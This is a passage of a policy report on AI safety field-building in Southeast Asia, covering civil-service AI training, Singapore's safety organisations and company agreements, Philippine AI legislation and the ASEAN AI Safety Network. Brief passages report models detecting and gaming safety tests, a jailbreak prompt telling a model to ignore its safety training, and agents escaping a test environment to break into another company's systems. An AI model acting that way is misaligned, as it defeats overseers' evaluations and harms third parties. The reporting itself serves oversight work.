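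AISA and its partners held the reception at the Canadian High Commission the next day to mark the launch of the 2026 edition of the international scientific report on AI safety. Bengio presented the report's findings on misuse, malfunctions of autonomous systems and wider disruption. His presentation probably gave the officials who came more direct exposure to research on severe risks than most government courses would.

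### Teaching officials to use AI

The largest programmes instead teach general AI and data skills. Singapore opened its Institute of Digital Government, a joint project of the digital ministry and the Civil Service College, on 18 September 2026. The Straits Times' *More than 150,000 public officers to receive AI, data training* reports that the institute plans to train more than 150,000 of the country's roughly 158,000 public officers by 2028. Every officer must complete modules on cybersecurity, data protection and AI literacy each year. There are also three levels of course, for beginners, people who know the basics and people who want to build tools. Agencies can hold workshops called AI Sprints, where staff try out solutions to problems from their own work. More than 1,000 officers had taken part since May.

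Singapore has also taught about 150 senior leaders, including permanent secretaries and agency heads, the basics of digital technology. A charity could not easily get that many senior people to take a course. Some of the leaders have built simple AI agents for themselves, and Cabinet members have attended similar sessions.

Apolitical, a company that runs an online network for public servants, has a still larger programme. Its Government AI Campus offers free courses in 12 languages with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and the Rockefeller Foundation. Apolitical (2026) announced in May that the campus had trained 500,000 public servants in 163 countries in less than a year. About 60% of them are from Rwanda and India. Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates have made the main course compulsory. Nearly 200,000 Rwandan public servants have completed it, at least 76% of them frontline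 workers. Another 100,000 public servants took it through the Indian government's training platform.

Companies have helped train civil servants in the Philippines. On 13 April 2026, more than 180 officials from 64 agencies attended a workshop in Pasig City that the US-ASEAN Business Council organised with a regional business group. Daily Tribune's *Gov't pushes practical AI adoption training* (2026) reports that global technology firms led the sessions, on subjects such as cloud systems, AI-driven processes and risk management. These firms know their products better than any outside teacher, but they also hope to sell them, so they have less reason to explain when an agency should wait or buy nothing.

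Diplomats get shorter and more political courses. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, taught officials from ASEAN countries online for four days in December 2025. According to Clingendael's *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026), the course covered the governance of civil and military AI, disinformation, and the use of AI in diplomats' own work. Participants also worked in groups to identify the most pressing AI risks for their institutions. Earlier, Singapore and Japan held a five-day course on AI, data governance and intellectual property for 21 senior officials from ASEAN, Oceania and the Indian subcontinent, according to IPOS International's *MFA x JSPP21 2025*.

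| Programme | Length | Officials | Main subjects | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISA Scholars | 12 weeks | Unknown | AI safety and governance | Part of AISA's mission, share of the course unknown |
| AISA workshop for parliaments | Half a day | Unknown | How models work, jailbreaking, rules for AI | Not among the listed harms |
| Institute of Digital Government | Yearly modules and optional courses | Over 150,000 by 2028 | AI literacy, data protection, cybersecurity, building tools | Not among the announced subjects |
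| Government AI Campus | Short online courses | 500,000 | Using AI in government | Not among the announced subjects |
| Clingendael course | Four days | Unknown | Civil and military governance, disinformation, AI in diplomacy | National security, but no mention of loss of control |
| Pasig City workshop | One day | Over 180 | Cloud systems, cybersecurity, data governance | Not among the announced subjects |

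Some of these courses may spend an hour on severe risks, since announcements leave out most of what is taught, but severe risks are unlikely to be a main subject in any of the large ones. Smaller courses follow the same pattern. In March 2025, Malaysia trained 200 civil servants to teach colleagues how to write, summarise and analyse data with generative AI, according to Đại biểu Nhân dân's *Malaysia upskills civil servants in AI tools*. A Canadian programme gave officials in Bhutan a day and a half of training on AI in public services, ethics and cybersecurity, The Star's *Bhutan, Canada partner to strengthen AI policy and governance* (2026) reports.

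Some training comes closer to AI safety. In August 2025, the US-ASEAN Business Council held a workshop on the region's AI safety ecosystem for ASEAN's working group on AI and officials from eight agencies (InDiplomacy, *USABC Workshop on ASEAN's AI Safety Ecosystem*, 2025). Singapore AISI helps partners in ASEAN and the wider region learn to test AI systems. Training in testing may be the most useful kind for a country that wants its own institute, because officials who have run a test themselves can judge someone else's results.

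More training on the use of AI is likely. In August 2026 the heads of ASEAN's civil services met in Siem Reap, Cambodia, and promised to improve their officials' ability to handle technologies like AI, partly through the region's network of public service training institutions. Their joint statement, summarised in Xinhua's *ASEAN civil service chiefs commit to AI, innovation for better public services* (2026), is mainly about better public services but also calls for responsible and ethical use, non-discrimination and privacy.

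The large programmes make sense on their own terms. A clerk who processes pension claims needs to know that a chatbot can invent a regulation, but has little need for a lecture on loss of control. General training may also make later safety training easier, since people who have never used a model have trouble judging warnings about it. But neither Apolitical's 500,000 nor Singapore's 150,000 belongs in a count of people who can govern the risks of advanced AI. Field-builders would probably gain more from an afternoon with Singapore's 150 senior leaders than from an extra module for everyone.

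### From a course to a changed policy

Suppose Dewi's friend Ratna, who preferred policy to research, now works in an Indonesian ministry that is about to buy AI agents. For a course to change what the ministry does, several things have to happen in order, and there is less evidence for the later ones.

Ratna has to get a place on a course, and her job has to involve decisions about AI. Organisers usually publish how many people came, and sometimes how many agencies sent them, but rarely how many participants write rules, buy systems or negotiate with other governments. Rwanda's figure for frontline workers is an exception, and it shows that most people who took the course there were not in policy jobs.

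The main evidence that civil servants learn from the training is what participants report about themselves. Apolitical found that 75% of public servants on its campus felt more confident using AI, but this has the same weakness as the confidence surveys from the courses for researchers. Apolitical also found, from more than 4,500 responses, that confident officials use AI more often and find more valuable uses for it. This could be because confidence leads people to use AI, or because people who already use it a lot become confident.

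Back at work, Ratna has to apply what she learned. She might add a clause to the contract that requires the supplier to test its agents in Indonesian and report any serious incident within a day. Apolitical's closest evidence that participants apply their training is that 84% of respondents agreed that the campus made them more effective at their jobs. There were just over 10,000 responses, about 2% of the number trained, and they probably came from the keener participants. Respondents could also have been thinking of routine tasks, such as writing emails faster.

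Ratna's director, the ministry's lawyers and perhaps the minister then have to accept the clause. AISA's target of one proposal with senior backing was better than a target number of participants because it aimed at this stage. The Philippine alumnus who worked on a bill also partly reached it. One case can show that a graduate was in the right place, but not that the fellowship changed what he or she did.

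Finally, the supplier has to comply with the contract clause, and the tests have to detect problems. Nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen, so the best available evidence would be intermediate measures, such as how many contracts require a test and how many incidents suppliers report. None of the programmes seems to publish such figures.

In an invented example, 30 officials finish a fellowship, half of them have relevant jobs, a third of those propose a change, and superiors accept one proposal in five, so only one policy changes (30 × ½ × ⅓ × ⅕ = 1). That could easily be worth the cost if the policy governs how a country of 280 million people buys AI agents, but it would be a poor return if it adds a paragraph to voluntary principles. The example also suggests that choosing participants carefully matters as much as teaching them well, because the same teaching would change two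 policies if everyone on the course had a relevant job.

Singapore could learn more than anyone else about the effects of training, because its AI Sprints take place agency by agency. If the institute added a session on the risks of AI agents and drew lots to decide which agencies got it first, it could compare their contracts a year later with those of agencies still waiting. This would measure what officials did rather than how they felt, and no agency would have to wait long for the session.

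### When trained officials change posts

A common objection to training civil servants is that they often change posts. Many governments move officials every few years to give them broad experience or to prevent corruption. AISA could spend 12 weeks training someone in a digital ministry who then moves to the fisheries ministry. If a third of officials change posts each year, only about 13 of 30 fellows would still be in the same job after two years, and the others' successors would start without the training. Members of parliament can also lose their seats in elections. Japan's safety institute has a similar problem because it borrows officials for only a year or two at a time.

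One reply is that officials who change posts take their knowledge with them. This is fairly convincing for general knowledge about AI, because health, defence and finance ministries all have to make decisions about it. It is less convincing for the details of how to evaluate an advanced model, which an official moved to fisheries would soon forget. It fails almost completely for crisis diplomacy, which depends on a particular official in one capital knowing whom to call in another, so when either moves, somebody has to introduce the successor.

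Governments can also train people continuously, so that an official's successor already knows the basics. Singapore requires every officer to take training modules each year, so a transfer hardly matters. Malaysia's approach of training trainers is cheaper and could work similarly if the 200 trainers keep teaching. A small charity could do the equivalent by helping a national civil service academy run the course itself. The three-day APCICT (2025) course in the Philippines on planning and managing government AI projects already has such a partner, the Development Academy of the Philippines.

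Another approach is to commit the ministry as well as the person. An Australian fellowship for Indonesian civil servants accepts only applicants who have a defined problem and a workable proposal for solving it. The applicant's ministry must also support the project during the fellowship and use the results afterwards, according to CSIRO's *AI SIP Fellowship*. That programme covers science and data more broadly, not AI safety, and a ministry can easily break its promise. But if Ratna arrived with the contract she was working on and left with a finished clause that her director had agreed to consider, the ministry could still use the clause after she transferred.

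AISA's mix of junior researchers and government staff may also help, because researchers at a university or think tank don't rotate as officials do. They can brief the next official and remind the ministry what it decided. AISA's policy database will also remain available when officials change posts, and the Kenyan delegation's account of the Kuala Lumpur sessions will still be in its parliament's library after the members who attended have left.

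Rotation is therefore a strong argument against expensive, one-off courses for individuals, but a weak one against training that governments repeat or tie to a specific piece of work. A fellowship like AISA's could be either kind. If its graduates leave behind a rule, a template or a colleague who can take over, the 12 weeks may have been worthwhile even if the graduates change posts the following year.

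## 2025 and 2026: Singapore becomes a regional centre

In 2023 volunteers alone ran Singapore's effective altruism chapter. By late 2026 the city had an AI safety charity with the equivalent of ten full-time staff, a residential research fellowship, a laboratory that tests Chinese models, and the research charity FAR.AI's first office outside the United States. Volunteers and foreign organisations built most of this, but the government gave them reasons to come and officials to work with, beginning with a meeting in April 2025.

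### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 researchers, officials and company employees from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on which research problems in AI safety were most urgent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj et al., 2025) sets out their conclusions. IMDA, which also sets basic policy for the country's safety institute, has made the meeting an annual forum, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*.

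They sorted the research into risk assessment, development and control. Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to pay its invoices. Risk assessment would measure how often the agent pays the wrong person and how much a thief could steal by deceiving it, using methods precise enough that an outside auditor would get the same answer. Development means specifying what the agent may do, designing it to stay within those limits, and checking that it does. Control covers monitoring the agent at work and stopping it if necessary. IMDA officials say in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that control originally also included research on how society can adapt to AI.

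Rivals can agree on research priorities more easily than on limits. The red lines that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024 would stop companies from building certain systems, but nobody had to give anything up to agree on research priorities in Singapore. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that sharing much of this research often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". That is plausible for methods of detecting deception in a model, but less so for research that makes agents more reliable, since unreliability is one of the main reasons customers don't buy them.

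The 2026 edition followed a second meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its main change was to make societal resilience a fourth area, because growing misuse and malfunctions had convinced the contributors that prevention was not enough. Resilience includes patching software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and sharing reports of serious incidents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also pay more attention to models that detect when someone is testing them, and to models that anyone can download, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents. One is "least privilege", or giving an agent only the permissions it needs, so the bank's agent could pay invoices but not open accounts.

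Nobody has to fund or carry out this research. Singapore's digital minister mentioned offers of funding for the priority projects at the May meeting but gave no amounts (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, but nobody from DeepSeek or Moonshot. IMDA shared the secretariat with Concordia AI, the field-building organisation in Beijing, and the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with extreme risks from technology. One of the three lead writers works for Concordia. Singapore gave outside groups far more influence by letting them help write a document that carries the country's name than it would have by inviting them to a panel.

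### A shared office that became a research organisation

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) began in early 2025 as a shared office with event space. SASH lists five members who gave short talks at its launch party, which 112 people attended. They worked for Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research, The Future Society and PlethorAI, most of which were based abroad. So Singapore already had safety researchers before SASH gave them a shared office.

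Its founder, Miro Plueckebaum, took part in the government's first meeting that April. SCAI's *Miro PLUECKEBAUM* (2025), a profile on the conference website, shows that Plueckebaum was dividing time between SASH and a research group at Oxford, and had earlier led product work for ByteDance in Singapore and Beijing. Few other founders of Asian safety groups had worked at a large Chinese technology company.

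SASH's only publicly known large funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a $336,000 recommendation for SASH, of which $36,000 depended on other people's donations. Impact Academy Limited was to receive the money on SASH's behalf. The recommendation was about 1% of the round. It was slightly smaller than the $369,000 for the ILINA Program in Nairobi and much smaller than the $919,000 for FAR.AI.

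In September 2025 SASH was looking for its first paid executive director. The advertisement, *Executive Director*, offered 120,000 to 150,000 Singapore dollars a year (roughly $92,000 to $115,000) but no help with a visa. The director would raise money, start a residency for experienced researchers, bring in other charities' courses, get to know officials, and handle the office's expenses and paperwork. SASH preferred someone who had already raised more than $500,000. It seems to have later divided the work. A year later Plueckebaum was managing director, and Vivian Leung, who had spent 12 years in the United Nations and similar bodies, was running the programmes.

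SASH's *Head of Operations*, a job advertisement from autumn 2026, reports that SASH has grown from 1.2 to 10 full-time-equivalent staff since December 2025 and plans to reach 20 within months. The post paid $125,000 to $175,000 or more, above what SASH had offered its director. Ten people at even $100,000 each would cost $1 million a year, about three times Tallinn's recommended grant, so SASH must have other substantial funders.

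The same advertisement shows that SASH is becoming more international. Plueckebaum lives mainly in London, some staff work remotely, and SASH is registering a British charity called Seabridge AI and planning a more global brand. SASH does not seem to be leaving Singapore, since it is also looking for a permanent office there for up to 40 people. But a group in Jakarta or Manila that hopes for its help may have to compete with projects in Europe.

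### The fellowship

SASH scheduled its first residential research fellowship for 21 September to 4 December 2026. Fellows would receive 5,000 Singapore dollars a month (about $3,850), housing, travel to and from Singapore, and up to $30,000 of computing per project. They would also have a research manager and meet a mentor every week. The mentors came from Tsinghua, Fudan and Concordia AI as well as Oxford, FAR.AI and the National University of Singapore. Fellows could work on technical safety, the governance of AI agents or loss of control.

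This is the mentored project that Dewi, the imaginary developer in Jakarta, would otherwise probably have had to look for in London or California. None of the region's safety institutes is known to offer one. But SASH wanted people with a record of strong technical work, so she would first need to take a course and do some research. Competition may also be severe, since SASH reports that its programmes attract up to 6,000 applicants per cohort. Even if it had 60 places, it would have to reject 99% of that many applicants. Some of them may have done little more than fill in a form, but the number suggests that there are more interested people than places.

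The Chinese mentors may be the fellowship's most unusual feature. A fellow who writes a paper with someone at Fudan has a colleague there afterwards, a closer connection than scientists form by signing the same statement. It is too early to know how many fellows will stay in Asia or keep working on safety.

### Identifying agents, inspecting data centres and testing Chinese models

SASH says it has published research on cyber risk and the governance of AI agents with the governments of Singapore and South Korea. This apparently includes a project with the two countries' safety institutes on identifying agents, which is separate from the institutes' test of whether agents leak private data. If a Seoul company's agent orders goods from a warehouse in Singapore, the warehouse needs to know which agent placed the order, who authorised it, and whom to hold responsible if it is fraudulent. An identity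 that only Korean systems recognise would be of little use, so countries need to agree on a method. Traceable identity is also one of the ten principles in the companion report to the 2026 Consensus.

SASH has also built a portable device that demonstrates inference verification, a way to check what an AI data centre is computing. If China and the United States agreed to run only approved models in certain data centres, one way to check would be for an inspector to record a sample of the data going in and out, repeat the calculation on a trusted computer, and compare the results. A mismatch could mean that the operator was running a different model. SASH has shown the device to officials and company employees in both countries, and is advertising for an engineer to direct further prototypes (*Verification Lead*). The device is still far from equipment that one government would trust inside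 another's data centre.

The auditing work began with Clement Neo, who had mentored WhiteBox's fellows in Manila, spoken at SASH's launch and worked at the Singapore AI Safety Institute. Neo then co-founded Neo Research with Plueckebaum, and SASH is now setting it up as a separate company. Neo's career is an example of how the city's small organisations help each other, because Neo brought useful contacts and experience from each employer or partner to the next.

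In June 2026 Neo Research found early signs that Chinese models can recognise when someone is testing them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026). Such a model might behave well in the test and differently afterwards, so a good result would be less reassuring. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that a three-year-old prompt instructing a model to ignore its safety training could still work on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6 resisted it.

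SASH describes this work as the first comprehensive, independent safety evaluation of a leading Chinese model. Concordia AI and a state-backed laboratory had already published tests of more than 20 models in 2025, so SASH's claim depends heavily on its evaluation being independent. Neo Research will have to protect that independence once it is a company and needs customers. Singapore's planned scheme to accredit private AI testers, which Teo announced in May 2026, might bring it customers.

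### FAR.AI's office

The charity FAR.AI announced the opening of its Singapore office on 29 July 2026 and intends it to be its base in Asia. It gave no headcount or budget. FAR.AI and IMDA are testing how persuasive chatbots are, so that officials can judge the danger to vulnerable users. FAR.AI had already worked with Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on a discussion paper about securing AI agents. It also does research with Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore, who sits on the steering committee of the Consensus.

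One of FAR.AI's employees had spoken at SASH's launch party more than a year before FAR.AI arrived. FAR.AI now provides a mentor for SASH's fellowship and could recruit future staff from it. Officials get to work with researchers they would struggle to hire on civil-service terms, and the government may act on the charities' results. According to Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*, the organisation also presented its report on AI safety in Singapore at an event that SASH supported, with an IMDA official on the panel.

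In her speech at the 2026 meeting, Teo said that SASH was working with IMDA and the United Nations Development Programme to connect the discussions with UN talks on AI governance. A minister in a larger country would rarely mention a charity as small as SASH, which had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff six months earlier.

### What the companies have agreed to do

Singapore reached agreements with four American AI companies between May and October 2026.

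| Company | Date | Safety work | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May | Not among the announced commitments | More than 300 million Singapore dollars, including an applied AI laboratory |
| Google | May | Safety benchmarks in several languages, tests of agents that operate computers | Training for teachers, engineers to help local companies |
| Microsoft | 12 June | Research on agents, multilingual tests, a paper on access to advanced models | – |
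| Anthropic | 13 October | Technical exchanges on evaluating models, incident response | Wider use of AI by companies and agencies |

The OpenAI agreement is mainly about investment. *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, a press release from the digital ministry (MDDI), describes the agreement as a way to strengthen the country's position in applied AI. Google's agreement covers both safety and adoption, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*.

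The Microsoft agreement (Malay Mail, 2026) is the only one of the four devoted to safety and security. IMDA and Microsoft will develop tests together, especially for languages other than English, and exchange research findings. They will also write a white paper with the Singapore AI Safety Institute on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to advanced models for testing. According to TechNode Global, the paper will cover what governments need and what the companies supplying the models have to consider. The paper could be useful, since South Korea's institute has no legal channel for receiving unreleased models, but the agreement does not commit Microsoft to providing access.

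Anthropic signed its agreement with Singapore's government the day before it opened an office there. The agreement covers safety, model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. The company will hold technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* reports Anthropic's regional head of policy as saying that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models. Any organisation can apply to use the latest released models to test its own cybersecurity. The British institute, by comparison, tested Mythos when it was not generally available. The 12 jobs Anthropic was advertising in Singapore were in areas such as sales, marketing, recruitment and finance, so the office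 is unlikely to employ many safety researchers soon.

At least three of the four agreements are memorandums of understanding, which normally record what the parties intend to do and can't be enforced in court. Their value will depend on whether they lead to published tests, shared incident reports or earlier access.

### Why Singapore, and what others could copy

In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo uses aviation to explain why a country without leading AI companies should care about safety. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus but, as an air hub, has to care how safely others build and maintain aircraft. She has also described safety as part of what Singapore offers investors, since the country can't outspend the largest powers. These arguments explain the government's interest, but many countries import AI and want investment, and few have attracted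 a comparable group of safety organisations.

A common explanation for Singapore's role is its neutrality between the United States and China. *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) describes the city as having positioned itself as a neutral hub. The Consensus supports this view, because it is hard to think of another recent safety document with contributors from both OpenAI and Huawei. But neutrality can't have been essential for bringing scientists from the two sides together, since Chinese scientists also attended the dialogues near Oxford and in Venice. It probably matters more for company employees and officials, who have to justify the trip to their superiors.

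State money is a weaker explanation. Singapore has promised 1 billion Singapore dollars over five years for public AI research, after spending more than 500 million from 2019 to 2023, according to JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years to boost AI*. Most of this money is not for safety. Even the grant for the centre that hosts the safety institute is smaller than the one-off budget of Japan's institute, and only part of the grant is for AI safety. SASH's known funding came from a foreign donor. The state's direct spending on safety went mostly to the institute, the meetings and the officials' time.

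English helped Singapore, since foreign staff can deal with officials and landlords without a translator. This is an advantage over Tokyo and Seoul. Manila shares it, but Singapore has an advantage there in its universities. The country already produced widely cited safety research, and researchers from at least four of its universities contributed to the 2026 Consensus. Hong Kong and Bangalore also have English and strong universities, but Hong Kong is part of China, which makes it a less obvious place for American officials to meet Chinese ones, and the Indian government's safety work is spread across many partner institutions.

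The most convincing explanation may be that a small organisation can find the right official. IMDA guides the safety institute, runs the annual meeting, signed the Microsoft agreement, and works with both FAR.AI and SASH. A charity that gets to know a few people there can take part in all of this, whereas Japan's institute involves twelve ministries and agencies. One city is not enough evidence to separate this cause from the others, and they probably strengthened each other. For example, without the universities, IMDA would have had fewer local researchers to invite.

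Other governments could copy much of this at little cost by holding an annual scientific meeting, letting charities help write its conclusions, and naming one official whom small groups can contact. Volunteers could copy the shared office. SASH had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff for most of its first year, and rent and salaries would be much lower in Manila. In October 2026 the UN's technology envoy recommended Singapore's safety institute itself as a model for every nation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Countries with few evaluation specialists would find the institute much harder to copy.

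Neutrality is the hardest part of Singapore's position for other Asian countries to copy. Japan, South Korea and the Philippines are military allies of the United States. Malaysia or Indonesia could plausibly host similar meetings, but they would have to compete with a city where many of the participants already know each other. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, compared Singapore's role in AI with its rise as a financial centre, which relied more on foreign firms' confidence than on a large home market. Financial centres tend to draw business and skilled people from their neighbours. Similarly, when a researcher from Manila takes a post at SASH, the group in Manila loses a teacher, even though the researcher stays in Southeast Asia.

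### Do the company agreements affect independence?

The largest conflict of interest is financial. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. The government therefore owns part of a company whose models its safety institute may test. It is also a customer, with more than 1,500 public technology staff using Anthropic's coding tool. OpenAI's commitment of more than 300 million Singapore dollars creates a similar problem, because a government may hesitate to embarrass a company that is about to open a laboratory. Officials can soften a report unprompted, even though GIC's managers probably don't tell evaluators what to publish and a critical report from a small institute would hardly change Anthropic's value.

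Singapore has publicly asked the companies for more than they promised in these agreements. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that in September 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong joined 21 other leaders in calling for mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. On the day of the Anthropic signing, Senior Minister K. Shanmugam asked for "full transparency immediately" after AI incidents. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

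These statements show that the government still speaks out despite the agreements, but they are weak evidence that it would criticise a particular partner. Anthropic's chief executive had already suggested giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, so Wong's signature did not put Singapore in conflict with the company. Teo called it "encouraging" when OpenAI praised the Singapore institute in an article on safety standards, which is awkward because the institute may have to criticise OpenAI.

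Teo has warned that countries may come to depend on AI systems they neither control nor can fully inspect. Singapore could reduce that danger by publishing the agreements in full, including any terms that let a company see or delay test results. It could also let Neo Research or a university repeat the institute's tests on the partners' models. The institute would demonstrate its independence most persuasively by publishing a serious fault in Claude or Gemini while its agreement with the developer is still in force.

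## 2025 and 2026: local groups, lawmakers and the ASEAN safety network

Few governments in Southeast Asia can afford a safety institute, an annual scientific meeting and officials with time for small charities, as Singapore can. In poorer countries, people who want safer AI have sought influence in cheaper ways, such as helping legislators write bills and working through ASEAN. The Philippines is the best example, because its Congress has been drafting an AI law with outside help and the country chaired ASEAN in 2026.

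### An AI law in the Philippines

Most governments in the region prefer voluntary guidelines on AI, but many Philippine legislators want binding rules. Jobs are one reason, according to Chua and colleagues' report for AISA and Brookings. Outsourcing firms employ about 1.3 million Filipinos and account for about 9% of the economy, and AI could do much of the call-centre and office work they do for foreign companies.

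Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026) counts about 40 House bills and seven Senate bills on AI in the current Congress. Salceda's *House Bill No. 57* may be the most relevant to field-building. It proposes a bureau for AI systems and an AI Safety Research Fund. Depending on its terms, the fund could let graduates of Manila's courses do publicly funded research in the Philippines. In the Senate, Pia Cayetano has introduced a bill to regulate AI. *Bill that seeks to regulate use of artificial intelligence filed in Senate* reports that her reasons for legislating included scientists' alarm about systems more intelligent than humans, as well as bias and false output.

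In the House, a technical working group is combining proposals into one substitute bill, the Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act. Outsiders can take part at this stage. The best-documented case is UP CIDS, the University of the Philippines centre that ran the bootcamp on explainable AI. Ebinezer Florano, a professor there, advised the House committee on 12 March 2026, according to UP CIDS. On 26 May the centre held a forum with 120 people online and 18 in the room, and polled them on 14 questions. Florano presented the poll results at the working group's second meeting on 13 July.

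UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* reports that the forum agreed on the outline of a law. In the poll, 82% wanted Congress to set general principles and leave the details to government agencies, and 92% supported imprisonment as a penalty. Respondents disagreed about who should be in charge. About half wanted a commission, but 39% would attach it to the department for information technology, 35% to the science department and 17% to the president's office. This choice matters to people with safety training because a body under the science department would probably hire more researchers, and one under the technology department more regulators.

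A smaller majority, 52%, favoured sorting AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to prohibited. This approach works well for a program with one task, such as ranking job applicants. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model can write a poem or help someone attack a power company. A local group that had studied such models could help the drafters with this problem.

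*Reconciling Stakeholder Consensus* (Florano, Marfil and colleagues, 2026), a brief for the working group, compares the forum's views with the bill and recommends, among other things, stronger human oversight and multi-year funding. The poll covered only people who chose to attend the forum, so it is weak evidence of what Filipinos in general want, but it gave Florano something specific to put before legislators. The meeting shows that UP CIDS had access to them. To show influence, someone would have to compare the final law with the brief and find changes that legislators were not already planning to make.

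The role of smaller groups is harder to judge. Safe AI Philippines (SAIPH) and AI4PH reportedly took part in the working group too, and an AI Resilience Institute was reportedly proposed that July. UP CIDS describes only its own contribution to the July meeting, not what the other groups asked for or how legislators responded.

An alumnus of an accelerator programme reportedly got the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into a House measure numbered 971. It is unclear whether this was a bill, which can become law, or a resolution, which usually expresses an opinion or asks a committee to look into something. A resolution could lead to a hearing where legislators learn about the subject, but it would not oblige a company to do anything. The wording also matters, since a phrase in the introduction has much less effect than a duty to test models.

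A university has an advantage in this work because its staff can attend weekday hearings as part of their jobs and legislators already know its name. Volunteers may also struggle with the timetable. Speakers at AISA's roundtable on the Philippines complained of one consultation that allowed only 10 days for comments and of a congressional hearing so long and unstructured that it produced no clear result. A small group would do best to draft its proposed wording before a consultation opens.

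The Ambit, a volunteer effort, brought people together to discuss AI policy for 15 months without formal funding. Chua and colleagues describe it as a success. Their main evidence for its effect is the Philippines' high place in an international index of responsible AI, but the index ranks countries, and many other people and organisations contributed to the Philippine result.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

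In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House, promised that the Philippines would present ASEAN with a legal framework for AI in 2026, based on the country's own draft law, according to Reuters' *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, house speaker says* (2024). Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, made more progress with a more modest idea.

*The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* (Gonzalez) reports that Malaysia's digital ministry studied whether a regional safety network was feasible and consulted the other members. Malaysia also made the network a priority economic project of its ASEAN chairmanship. On 26 October 2025, at their summit in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to establish the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE (ASEAN, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment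 of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) lists ten adopting states, which do not include Timor-Leste, a country that joined ASEAN at the same summit.

The network is supposed to share knowledge, coordinate research, help train people and support governments that are writing safeguards. It will assist two existing bodies, the regular meeting of senior digital officials and a working group on AI governance that Singapore leads. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* explains that participation is voluntary and the network's decisions are not binding. For example, it could offer Laos a set of safety tests, but could not require Laos to use them or a company to hand over a model. The declaration names civil society as a partner, so a group in Manila or Jakarta has a good argument for being consulted, but no right to a seat.

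The declaration left funding to ministers, and there is no known budget. This may be the most important gap, because even a small secretariat needs staff, and translating and running tests in several languages costs more than holding meetings.

The network has progressed more slowly than planned. In August 2025, the first rollout was due by early 2026 (The Sun, *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit*, 2025). Malaysia was then to bring a formal proposal to the digital ministers in January 2026 (US-ASEAN Business Council, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025). The ministers met in Hanoi that month and endorsed the leaders' declaration, and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). In July, ASEAN's secretary-general was still promising to establish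 the network formally by the end of the year (ASEAN, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026). In early December, it was unclear whether ASEAN would meet that deadline.

The Philippines promoted AI legislation as ASEAN chair. In February 2026 the new House speaker, Faustino Dy, urged other ASEAN parliaments to pass laws on responsible AI and warned that terrorists could misuse the technology, Lalu (2026) reports. But the AI declaration that leaders adopted in Manila in November was far from the legal framework Romualdez had promised. It focuses on helping small businesses use AI, according to ANI's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*, and encourages voluntary rules, human oversight and protection of personal data.

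Japan may provide some of what the network lacks. At the Manila summit, Prime Minister Takaichi highlighted a new Japan-ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership (Daily Tribune, *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI*, 2026). A text on AI cooperation from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications mentions the network as one way for Japan and ASEAN to work together on safety. Japan's AI safety institute has a large budget but too few staff, so it could more easily pay for tests in Southeast Asian languages than send people to run them.

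Singapore took over the chair for 2027 and has more experience of testing models than any other member. Chua and colleagues hoped it would use the year to produce a regional declaration on AI governance and a plan up to 2030. However, its announced priorities are wider use of AI and easier movement of data across borders (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). For the network to benefit, Singapore would have to lend its expertise to a secretariat in another country.

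### What AISA and Brookings found

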